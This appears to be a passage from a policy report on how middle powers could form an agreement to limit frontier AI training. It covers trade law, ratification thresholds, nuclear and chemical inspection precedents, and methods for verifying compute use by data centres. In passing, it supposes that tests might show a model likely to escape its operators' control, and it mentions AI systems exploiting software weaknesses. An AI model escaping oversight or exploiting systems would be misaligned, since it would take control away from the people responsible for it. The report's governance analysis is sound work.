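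Assured access to frontier models would probably be the most attractive benefit, but middle powers own few such models. *Capability club*, an early 2026 proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reports that the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 and the rest of the world released 13. Members could sign contracts with American developers, but these would be only as reliable as American policy. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service entirely for several weeks in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Members could instead offer access to their own companies' models. But Mistral, the best-known European developer, has published many of its models for anyone to download, so members could not keep those from outsiders.

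Computing power is easier to withhold, because a data centre's operator can refuse to open an account. ECFR suggests that the European Union give other middle powers access to its planned "AI Gigafactories", a €20 billion programme for sites with up to 100,000 advanced chips each. In return, partners would contribute money and share their own facilities. Britain and Canada, for example, both have public computing programmes. Members would own the shared facilities and could reserve the benefit for the club.

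A site with 100,000 chips would be hard to reconcile with a limit on training. If each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, the rate used earlier for Nvidia's H100, the site would reach MIRI's proposed cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Members would have to use most of the site for running models rather than training large ones. That would still be useful to a hospital or a ministry, but ECFR wants the club to compete at the frontier and does not propose any limit. It argues that most middle powers are not interested in joint regulation for now, citing Japan's innovation-focused AI law and India's light-touch approach.

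Members can already produce shared evaluations of AI models. Britain and Japan both have public institutes that test advanced models. But under the Paris declaration, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, so a government could read them without signing anything. Members could withhold sensitive results from non-members, such as the exact method that made a model help with a cyberattack. But if the results showed that a model was likely to escape its operators' control, members would want every government that used it to know.

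Warnings about incidents are similar. After the leaders' online meeting in October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme in which interested countries would share reports of AI failures securely. It would include near misses, as aviation reporting does, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Members could keep the reports to themselves, at least for a while, but once a software company fixes the weakness that an AI system exploited, everyone who installs the update is protected. Members also need outsiders' reports more than outsiders need theirs, because most of the serious incidents so far have happened at American companies.

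Help against cyberattacks comes closest to a pure club benefit. A response team rebuilding a Norwegian hospital's network cannot work on another one at the same time, and governments can easily refuse to send it. Britain, Canada and Australia have strong cyber agencies, but they also rely on intelligence from the United States, which they could not pass to other members without American consent. States can also cooperate on security without accepting limits on AI, as Britain and Norway do in their joint statement from the Cabinet Office. An agreement to limit AI would therefore have to offer substantially more than its members' existing alliances.

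### Selling only to members that test

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers use their largest asset, their market, as leverage over AI companies. Companies could sell in the members' combined market only if they tested their models before release and let independent auditors check them. Members would share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and would prepare a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The essay names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU states as possible participants. Together, these countries produce nearly 29 per cent of the world's output, slightly more than the United States.

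A company would take its new model to an evaluator that all the members recognised. If the model passed, the company could sell it in every member state without repeating the tests. If it failed, the company would have to fix it or keep it out of the market. American and Chinese companies could sell there on the same terms as everyone else, even though their governments had not joined.

Making access to the members' market conditional on testing would probably be enough to make companies test. A developer that earned 30 per cent of its profit there should accept any condition that cost it less than 30 per cent of its total profit, and audits would cost far less. But if obeying a cap on training would let competitors take half of its business in other markets, the developer would do better to leave the members' market.

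Companies can also leave a market temporarily and let the public complain. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal AI models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because the rules were too unpredictable. If hospitals and businesses in member states lost access to the best models while competitors abroad kept it, member governments would face pressure to relax the tests.

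A test before sale would also come too late to stop a developer from training a dangerous model and using it internally, for example to automate its own research. To cover training and internal use, members would have to make access to their market depend on what a company does in its laboratories abroad, and find a way to verify this.

The market condition does little to reward governments for joining. If a developer sells the same version of its model everywhere, people in non-member countries also get the tested version. But this free riding matters less than it would under a cap on training, because a government gives up little by requiring a test. A few governments with large markets could start the scheme without waiting for everyone else.

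### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to treat one WTO member's goods or services worse than another's. They also generally forbid export bans. An AI agreement whose members bought AI services from one another but refused them from WTO members outside the agreement would break the first rule unless an exception applied. A ban on selling chips to those outside states would break the second.

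The WTO's general exceptions allow measures that are necessary to protect human life or health, provided that they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A dispute over shrimp shows how the condition on discrimination is applied. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that did not make their fishing fleets protect sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but objected that the United States demanded essentially the same programme everywhere and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. After the United States allowed comparable methods and negotiated with the other countries, the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001.

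By this reasoning, a rule that every AI model must pass the same safety test has a good chance of surviving a WTO challenge, and accepting equivalent foreign tests would improve that chance. A rule that excludes a model only because its developer is American or Chinese has a much weaker case. The Montreal Protocol exempted non-parties that met its limits from its trade bans, which would be worth copying for the same reason. No country ever challenged those bans at the WTO.

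Members could also invoke the security exception, which covers action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". It applies only in certain circumstances, and the most relevant is war "or other emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that governments cannot simply declare such an emergency, and that panels can check whether one exists. In 2022, other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium qualified. A government that bought American AI services until the day the agreement took effect would struggle to show that the same services were now part of an emergency, unless something serious had happened since.

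Losing a WTO case may not matter much, because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did over its steel tariffs. But many likely members, including the European Union, Canada, Japan and Australia, have joined China in an arrangement to settle appeals by arbitration, so China could still obtain a final ruling against them. The United States is not part of that arrangement, but it can retaliate in other ways and has shown that it will do so without the WTO's permission.

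### Waiting until enough states have joined

An entry threshold, like the one in the middle-power plan, lets a state ratify early without having to act until enough others have joined. In the example with retaliation, suppose the agreement takes effect once 16 states have ratified it. The first 15 give up nothing by ratifying. If the sixteenth ratifies, each member gets 11.5, which is 16 minus 3.5 for restraint and 1 for retaliation by the four states still outside. If it doesn't, everyone gets nothing. Once the agreement is in force, the four outsiders also gain by joining, and their gains grow as fewer states are left to retaliate. All 20 states end up joining, whereas four founders who started immediately would have been worse off and probably given up.

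Setting the threshold too low would waste this opportunity. If the agreement took effect with 12 states, each member would get 6.5, but any of them could do better by leaving. No other state would want to join, and the group would shrink. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty normally stays in force even if its membership falls below the number needed to start it, so the founders would have to add a clause if they wanted the agreement to end at that point.

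A threshold also works badly without penalties. Suppose members say only that they will act if all 20 states join, and not otherwise. If 19 ratify, each of them would gain 15.5 by going ahead anyway, so they will be tempted to drop the condition. The last state can see this. If the others go ahead, it would get 19 by staying out and 16.5 by joining, so it has good reason to wait and see whether they keep to the condition.

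The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states had ratified it, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect on 1 January 1989, just over 15 months after governments adopted it.

### Who could meet the 20 per cent thresholds

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world GDP in 2026 at $128 trillion, so the middle-power plan's threshold of 20 per cent of world GDP is $25.6 trillion. The United Nations estimated the world's population at 8.09 billion in 2023, so the plan's threshold of 20 per cent of world population is about 1.62 billion people.

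The table applies both conditions to several possible groups. "Rich democracies" means the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland, Israel, Norway, New Zealand and Iceland. The group leaves out Taiwan, which is unlikely to join and would add only 0.8 percentage points to the group's share of GDP and 0.3 points to its share of population.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both? |
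|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 states that first signed the Call for Control | 15.8% | 6.0% | No |
| Those 20 and the rest of the EU | 25.3% | 9.5% | No |
| Those 20 and India | 18.9% | 23.8% | No |
| Rich democracies | 32.1% | 9.8% | No |
| Rich democracies and India | 35.3% | 27.5% | Yes |
| Rich democracies, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico | 37.4% | 20.3% | Yes |
| The possible participants named by LaForge and Orr | 28.6% | 28.9% | Yes |

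The Call's first signatories miss both thresholds. Population is by far the harder one to meet, since they would need another 1.13 billion people. India could supply all of them, but the group would still be about $1.4 trillion short on GDP, a gap that any one of France, Britain or Japan could close. Using World Bank figures for 2025 would change little, since the 20 states' share of GDP would be 15.4 per cent. Nine more countries signed soon after the launch, according to The Independent Singapore, but the group would still fall short on population unless the nine included India or several of the largest developing countries.

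The rich democracies have far more economic weight than they need but less than half the population, leaving them about 830 million people short. They could close that gap without India, but they would have to persuade at least four large developing countries with very different interests. Even Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria together have only about 757 million people.

This would give India a strong bargaining position, much like the one it had in the ozone treaty negotiations, when it held out for money and got it. In return for signing, it could reasonably ask for computing power, cheap access to members' models or help with testing. The founders could avoid these concessions by dropping the population condition, and the rich democracies could then start at once. But the agreement would then look like an attempt by rich countries to decide how everyone else may use AI, which would make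 it harder to attract the developing countries that signed the Call.

The thresholds also measure the wrong thing if the members' power comes mainly from the chip industry. India, Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Brazil, Canada and South Korea would together meet both thresholds. The agreement could then take effect without the Netherlands or Japan and their lithography machines and chipmaking chemicals. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by counting consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricted. Counting computing power would not work for middle powers, because they have so little of it.

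The founders could instead name the states that must join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does this with a list of 44 states, all of which must ratify it before it takes effect. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because any listed state can block it by not ratifying, and several have. A shorter list of only the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be easier to complete, but a superpower that wanted to stop the agreement would have to persuade only one of them to stay out.

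## How member states can inspect one another

Members that give up income from AI will want evidence that the others are giving it up too. The Paris Declaration does not provide for this, but a binding limit would probably require members to inspect one another, either directly or through a body they run jointly. States already do this in several fields, and the most useful precedent for a group of middle powers comes from Brazil and Argentina.

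### Why two rivals opened their nuclear plants

For much of the 1970s and early 1980s, Argentina and Brazil were under military rule, and both secretly developed uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or for bombs. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered discriminatory, and they were quarrelling over hydroelectric dams.

*"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), which draws on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, traces how this changed. The two governments settled the dispute over the dams in 1979, and Brazil quietly helped Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982. Both countries then returned to civilian rule. In 1985 Argentina proposed a joint system to control both countries' nuclear work, and in 1987 and 1988 the two presidents toured each other's once-secret enrichment plants. Inspections would show foreign suppliers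 and critics that both programmes were peaceful, without requiring either country to join the treaty.

Argentina and Brazil originally planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's sites. Negotiators then realised that if an Argentine official found something wrong in Brazil, one government would in effect be accusing the other. According to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018), the two countries also disliked the regional treaty against nuclear weapons because it let members request special inspections of one another, which they thought could cause conflicts. So in 1991 they created a joint agency to stand between them, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). A Brazilian expert compared it to cotton between two crystals. ABACC would also stand between both countries and the International Atomic Energy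 Agency (IAEA), at a time when Brazilians worried about industrial espionage.

### How ABACC works

Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. Each country names two of the four commissioners who govern the agency and six of its twelve senior staff, and the two top officials swap posts every year. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and the agency calls them in for particular missions.

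ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 112 inspections that year at about 75 facilities, and 61 visits to check the design of plants. These took 543 inspector-days, roughly the working year of two and a half people. The year was busy because Brazil was moving spent fuel into storage. Seventeen of the inspections were unannounced, 15 of them in Brazil. The agency found no evidence that Brazil or Argentina had broken the rules. ABACC reports that it carried out another 119 inspections in 2025. By April 2025 it had carried out more than 3,500 inspections since its creation, including more than 350 unannounced ones, according to its secretary, Marzo (2025).

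Most visits follow an annual plan. The agency can also order a special inspection if it cannot learn enough from a country's reports and the routine visits. Inspectors write their report at the headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, and the agency sends its assessment to the inspected country's nuclear authority, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

The IAEA verifies alongside ABACC and shares cameras and other equipment with it, but takes its own measurements and draws its own conclusions. The Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) contains the four-party agreement that governs this arrangement. The IAEA must normally give a day's or a week's notice, depending on the site, but it can make some routine visits at random without notice.

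The two countries can restrict the IAEA in several ways. They can reject individual inspectors, although the IAEA's board may step in if repeated refusals hold up inspections. On routine visits, inspectors may see only the records and agreed points in a plant. Either country can require them to study sensitive designs on the premises rather than take copies away. Looser rules apply to fuel for nuclear submarines, which Brazil plans to build, and the IAEA may not demand classified information about how that fuel is used. The agency needs the consent of the countries concerned to publish even summary information about nuclear material.

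In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of talks the IAEA accepted a compromise in which the centrifuges stayed behind panels but inspectors could examine the pipes and valves that connected them. This is an example of managed access, in which the host hides secrets unrelated to the inspectors' question but still lets them answer it. The inspectors needed to know how much uranium went in and came out, and how enriched it was, and they could learn this without knowing how Brazil built its centrifuges.

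### What ABACC's record proves

ABACC probably made it easier for Brazil and Argentina to believe that the other had stopped working towards nuclear weapons, rather than persuading either to stop. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has said that ABACC "helped end a potential disastrous nuclear arms race", according to the IAEA's coverage of ABACC's thirtieth anniversary, but much of the change came before ABACC existed. Brazil's president symbolically closed the country's intended nuclear test site in 1990, and ABACC was created the next year. ABACC's clean record doesn't show that it would catch a determined cheat, because neither country is known to have tried to cheat since 1991.

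Alvim and Guimarães argue that inspectors have a natural motive to prevent a neighbour from acquiring nuclear weapons. Alvim was the first Brazilian secretary of ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, so he is hardly neutral, but the argument makes sense for two countries that have reason to fear each other. The argument is weaker for an AI agreement with 20 members. If Norway suspected Canada of cheating, it might keep quiet and hope that one of the other 18 would complain.

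The arrangement also had to convince outsiders. In the 1980s some Western observers feared that Brazil and Argentina might build a bomb together, and two partners in a secret programme could pass each other's inspections. The IAEA's presence addresses that worry. ABACC took three years to convince the IAEA that it could do serious technical work. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, accepted the four-party agreement as an alternative to the IAEA's stricter inspection protocol when deciding who may buy sensitive technology, so the two countries also benefited commercially from their inspections.

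### Euratom and Antarctica

In 1974, West Germany suggested a South American inspection body modelled on Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Euratom dates from 1957 and covers the countries of the European Union. Its inspectors work for the European Commission rather than for national governments, so it is a central agency for a limited group of states.

Euratom's inspectors can enter any place that holds civil nuclear material, at any time. A government can send officials to accompany them but may not use this to delay them. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice to order access. Material for defence is exempt, which matters mainly for France. The Commission shares its findings with the government concerned and with the IAEA, which does its own checks. Euratom has been willing to confront a large member. In 2004 the Commission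 formally ordered Britain to fix an old storage pond at Sellafield, where inspectors could not properly check the nuclear material. An AI agreement that included Canada and Japan would have no common court that could order a member to admit inspectors.

Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military activity on the continent, member states inspect one another without an inspection agency. Any state with a vote at the treaty's meetings can send its own citizens to inspect any other state's station at any time, without permission or grounds for suspicion. The inspected state can comment on the inspectors' report before it goes to the other voting states and then to the public. States have carried out dozens of inspections since 1963. Inspectors have often found environmental problems, such as poor waste storage, but have never publicly reported a forbidden military base.

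Antarctica is an easy case for inspection because its research stations hold few secrets, but the stations are hard to reach. An inspecting state needs ships or aircraft, so a fairly small number of states carry out most inspections, and some stations go many years without one. A data centre outside Oslo is much easier to reach, but its owner has far more secrets to protect.

### Open Skies and the quota

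The Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs. Each state had to accept a fixed number of flights a year, so a flight did not amount to an accusation. The observers announced their arrival 72 hours ahead and submitted a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. The host's officials flew with them and could inspect the cameras, whose resolution the treaty limited to about 30 centimetres. The host could not use secrecy as a reason to keep them away from a site, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. By 2020 members had made more than 1,500 flights.

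Russia nevertheless limited flights over its Kaliningrad region and near Georgia's border. The United States cited these restrictions when it left in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to share images of Russian territory with the United States, and left in December 2021 after they did not give the assurances it wanted. The treaty remains in force, but its main purpose was to let Russia and the West watch each other, and most of the remaining members are allies.

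A middle-power agreement would not lose the United States in this way, but members that share intelligence with Washington would still face Russia's question about whether they would pass on what they learned. A country might hesitate to open its data centres to British or Canadian inspectors if it thought the results would reach American companies.

### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a central agency that regularly inspects declared sites. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The agency's executive council of 41 member states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, for instance because they consider the request frivolous.

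The convention also has the most detailed rules on managed access. The inspected country can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to what is relevant to the inspection. It can let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only some members of the team to a sensitive area. If it denies full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is obeying the convention. It sees a draft of the report within 20 days. The final version, with the inspected country's comments, goes to the country that asked for the inspection, the executive council and then the other members.

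No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did so would be publicly accusing another of having chemical weapons. It might have to reveal what its spies knew, and it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The accused country might also demand an inspection in return. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons only to analyse samples taken in England. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but the longer states leave it unused, the more hostile the first request will seem.

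The timetable would be far too slow for AI. A host can keep inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. In that time, the site with 100,000 chips described earlier could complete 15 training runs the size of MIRI's proposed cap, and its operator could delete the records much faster. An AI agreement would do better to copy Open Skies and give every member a few visits a year that it can make without giving a reason.

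### Money laundering and the power of a list

The main example outside security is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has 40 recommendations for laws and supervision. Officials from several countries' finance ministries, regulators and police forces evaluate another country every few years. They study its laws, then spend about two weeks there assessing whether they work. The country comments on the draft report, the full membership debates it, and the FATF publishes the result. The country can dispute its ratings but cannot block them on its own.

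The FATF may put countries with poor results on its public "grey list" until they fix specific problems. It does not fine them, but banks read the list and may charge more for business there or avoid it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, based on data from 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017.

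That is a very large effect, and other studies have less dramatic findings. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments but sent as many as before. A 2017 study of offshore centres by Olga Balakina and colleagues found no general tendency for capital to avoid countries on the FATF's earlier blacklist. The effect of a listing is also hard to separate from that of the weak banks or political trouble that led to it. Listing probably does real damage to some countries, but 7.6 per cent of GDP is not a safe prediction for the next country listed.

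Critics say that the FATF treats powerful countries gently. In 2016 it rated the United States "non-compliant" on four recommendations, including the one on identifying the real owners of companies, but never put it on the grey list. That was defensible because listing depended on a country's overall results, and the United States did well on many other points. The FATF has also grey-listed some of its own members, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But poor countries have made up much of the list, and they often lack the trained staff to meet the standards. The FATF partly accepted this criticism in 2024, when it changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors.

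Peers can also be too hard on enemies. In 2021 India's foreign minister reportedly told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the FATF's grey list. Pakistan had failings to correct, but the remark made it easier to dismiss the listing as Indian policy.

Better evidence of favouritism comes from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human-rights records. In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but also more likely to accept criticism from them. Members of an AI agreement among friendly middle powers, such as Canada and Norway, would probably also be reluctant to criticise one another, but receptive to the criticism they did get.

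### Mutual inspection or a central agency

Mutual inspection can be cheap. By NTI's figures, ABACC had spent around $20 million by the time it had made about 1,200 inspections, or some $17,000 per inspection. In 2024 it used about seven inspector-days per facility. At that rate, an AI agreement covering 200 data centres would need about 1,450 inspector-days a year, the work of seven full-time people. The true figure could be much higher, because examining the records of a large computer system may take longer than counting fuel rods, and planning the visits also takes time.

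Members need a joint office to avoid duplicating inspections. If 20 members each inspected every other member separately, they would need 380 sets of visits ($20 \times 19$). A joint office could send one team to each member and let all 20 rely on the results.

Borrowed inspectors also bring expertise that a central agency might struggle to hire, since AI companies pay far more than international organisations. ABACC argues that its inspectors do better work because they come from the nuclear industry. Expertise also helped before the agency existed, when scientists and officials from both countries met regularly and designed much of the system themselves, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But AI expertise is unevenly spread. Britain has its AI Security Institute, while many possible members have few specialists, so a handful of countries could end up inspecting all the rest.

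People who know how a rival's systems work are also the most able to steal from them. An engineer on loan from Mistral might learn a lot from a week in a Japanese laboratory. Permanent international staff have less reason to pass secrets to a competitor, but a central agency can still be used for spying. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. When this came out in 1999, it gave Iraq a powerful argument against the inspectors.

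The risk of collusion is the stronger reason to include inspectors from outside the group. During the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's checks amounted to self-inspection by American allies, and the IAEA eventually inspected alongside Euratom. Members of an AI agreement might similarly overlook one another's breaches, especially if their companies were working together. The United States and China would have little reason to trust the members' assurances when deciding whether to join.

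The best arrangement is probably one like ABACC's, with a small joint office, inspectors on loan and an independent body (in ABACC's case, the IAEA) that checks their work. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, though the international institution proposed in the Call for Control could eventually take on that role. Until then, members could invite experts from countries outside the agreement to observe, but this would let those countries see inside the members' data centres.

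### What an inspection might look like

The following procedure is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Suppose 20 members have agreed to MIRI's cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP on training and together have 200 large data centres.

1. Each member declares every data centre above an agreed size, with its owner, its number of chips and any large training runs completed or planned. Operators must keep their records for at least two years.
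2. A joint office draws 50 sites at random each year, so any one site has a 25 per cent chance of a visit in a year and a 58 per cent chance over three years. To prevent favouritism, the office puts the sites in a secret order before each draw and publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, which would expose any later change. Each member then submits a sealed random number, and the sum of these numbers picks a place on the list. The office reveals the list after the visit. Each member can also choose two further sites a year, declared or undeclared, without giving a reason.
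3. The office picks five inspectors from a list of people the members have nominated. None may come from the host country or work for a competitor of the operator. The host can reject two of them but must accept their replacements.
4. The office gives the host 24 hours' notice. From that moment the operator may not delete any records, and it must make a complete copy of them under seal.
5. The inspectors arrive with a written question: has any training run here exceeded the cap since the last inspection? They compare the operator's records with measurements of the machines.
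6. The operator can hide its customers' names, its training data and the model itself, since the question is only about the amount of computation. For everything it hides, it must offer another way to get the answer. It might, for example, let one inspector whom both sides accept read a disputed file on the premises. If the team still cannot answer the question, it records what the operator refused to show.
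7. Within 20 days the inspectors write down whether they found a breach, found none or could not tell. They give their evidence, and any inspector who disagrees can add a dissent. The option of "could not tell" matters because friendly inspectors might otherwise give an uncooperative host a pass.
8. The host has ten days to reply. It can correct mistakes, ask the office to remove trade secrets and attach its own account, but it cannot change or block the finding. The office sends the finding and the reply to every member on the same day and publishes a summary. If the inspectors found a breach, the members then decide on a penalty under separate rules.

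## What inspectors could measure in data centres and chip supplies

Inspectors can check whether a data centre has broken a training cap only if they know the site exists. The cap limits the total number of operations in a run, and today's chips keep no count that a foreign inspector could trust. Inspectors therefore have to work out the total from how many chips the site holds, how long they ran and what they were doing.

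### How long it takes to break the cap

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets these limits:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No oversight |
| From $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from inspectors, and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Ban |
| More than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Ban |

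Every operation counts in full toward the cap, even if the developer uses less precise numbers. Chips process those numbers faster, so the developer can finish sooner but isn't allowed more operations.

At a site with 1,000 chips that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a run of $10^{24}$ operations would take $10^{24} / (1{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}) = 2.5 \times 10^6$ seconds, or about 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic and fuller use of the chips, and get 11.7 days. Either way, the site could break the cap between two annual visits, so inspectors would need reliable records or equipment left on site.

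The draft lets clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, stay outside declared sites. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the cap at the slower rate and two years at the faster one.

Other designs set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would ban training only above $10^{27}$ FLOP. A thousand chips would need 79 years to reach that limit, and 100,000 chips would need more than nine months. Cheating would therefore take an enormous site, which is easy to find. But the higher limit also permits models trained with a thousand times as much computation, and nobody knows whether those would be safe.

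### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest thing to count. Few factories make the main processors; Aaron Scher of MIRI guessed there were about three in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on MIRI's plans. Inspectors at those factories could record every AI chip that left, which would show how many new chips exist and who bought them first. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for such chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

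A group of middle powers would struggle to count AI chips through the companies that make them, since the factories are mostly in Taiwan and the designers are American. Sales records from South Korean memory makers could be a partial substitute. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so the amount of memory sold would put a ceiling on the number of AI chips. The estimate would be rough, because newer chips carry more memory and buyers can stockpile it.

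Nvidia's chips become harder to track after the first sale because they can pass through server builders, distributors and small resellers before they reach a data centre. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten methods that could be ready within about a year to enforce American export controls. They rate checks on invoices and shipping papers low for effectiveness, since a determined smuggler can forge documents or hide behind shell companies.

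Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that something like a million would remain unexplained, enough for a thousand sites of 1,000 chips each. Members would therefore have to find existing chips as well as count new ones.

### Checking that the chips are still there

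Under the MIRI draft, each country would give inspectors a register of its clusters with the location, type and serial number of every chip, and update it every 90 days. It would announce transfers two weeks ahead. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere.

Inspectors can then visit a site and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as established and highly effective, but expensive. A visit shows only what is there that day, and inspectors can be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced the smuggled servers with dummies carrying copied labels and serial numbers,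 and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on and check the identity of the people showing them around. Video tours cost less, but an operator could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

Members could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Oslo receives the reply within four milliseconds of sending the request, the chip must be within 400 kilometres. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip in Shanghai could not reply that quickly. A cheat could try to extract the key and put it in another device near Oslo. Nobody uses this method to enforce export controls yet, but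 Avellar and Grunewald expect it to be cheap and highly effective.

They give an equally high rating to the much simpler idea of asking the owner at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. An owner who has sold those chips on cannot comply. Nobody uses this method for export controls either.

### What the chips computed

Inspectors could know that 1,000 chips are in Norway without knowing what they are used for. At the rate above, the chips could complete more than twelve runs the size of the cap in a year, so a single run would take about 8 per cent of the site's annual capacity. To rule out a breach from records alone, inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the chips' time.

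Inspectors would usually start with the operator's own records, including the training code and a log of which chips ran which job. An operator can falsify these, for instance by describing a training run as ordinary work for customers. To test the records, inspectors can rerun a small, randomly chosen piece of a declared job on other chips and see whether they get the same result. This can expose a false description, but not a job that the operator left out. The check also requires access to code and data that companies guard closely.

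Physical measurements can help inspectors detect computing jobs missing from a site's records. Sensors can record power use, heat and network traffic, which usually differ between training a model and running a finished one. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas groups that serve customers exchange little data with one another. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups, which would make large training runs very slow but still let the site serve customers. In his talk, Scher described this kind of work as early-stage research. The right limits are uncertain, and better methods for training over slow connections would make them less effective.

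*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that goes into and out of a cluster. Inspectors could compare this record with the operator's account, and the two sides would not need to trust the same chip. The method does not determine which jobs break the rules, and it does not cover undeclared chips.

The most convenient method would be hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running and inspectors check the signature remotely. But the owner has the chip, and an owner that is a state, or has a state's help, can spend years and a great deal of money trying to break the chip's security. Owners of existing chips can also decline to install the necessary update. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand secret tampering by a government.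 Replacing or adapting the chips already in use would take longer.

The methods that work today mostly need people on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit, designed to catch active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely on on-site inspectors, including the 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Only three include rerunning declared jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite work from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, on chips that would enforce limits automatically.

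If no other method gives enough confidence, the operator can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off, which is the fallback in the MIRI draft. This works now, but the owner loses all income from them.

### How many sites to visit

Suppose the members have declared 200 data centres and inspectors visit 40 of them at random in a year. If five sites are in breach, the chance of visiting at least one of the five is

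$$1 - \frac{160 \times 159 \times 158 \times 157 \times 156}{200 \times 199 \times 198 \times 197 \times 196} \approx 0.68.$$

If only one site is in breach, the chance is $40/200 = 20$ per cent. Visiting 50 sites, as in the procedure sketched earlier, raises the two figures to 77 and 25 per cent.

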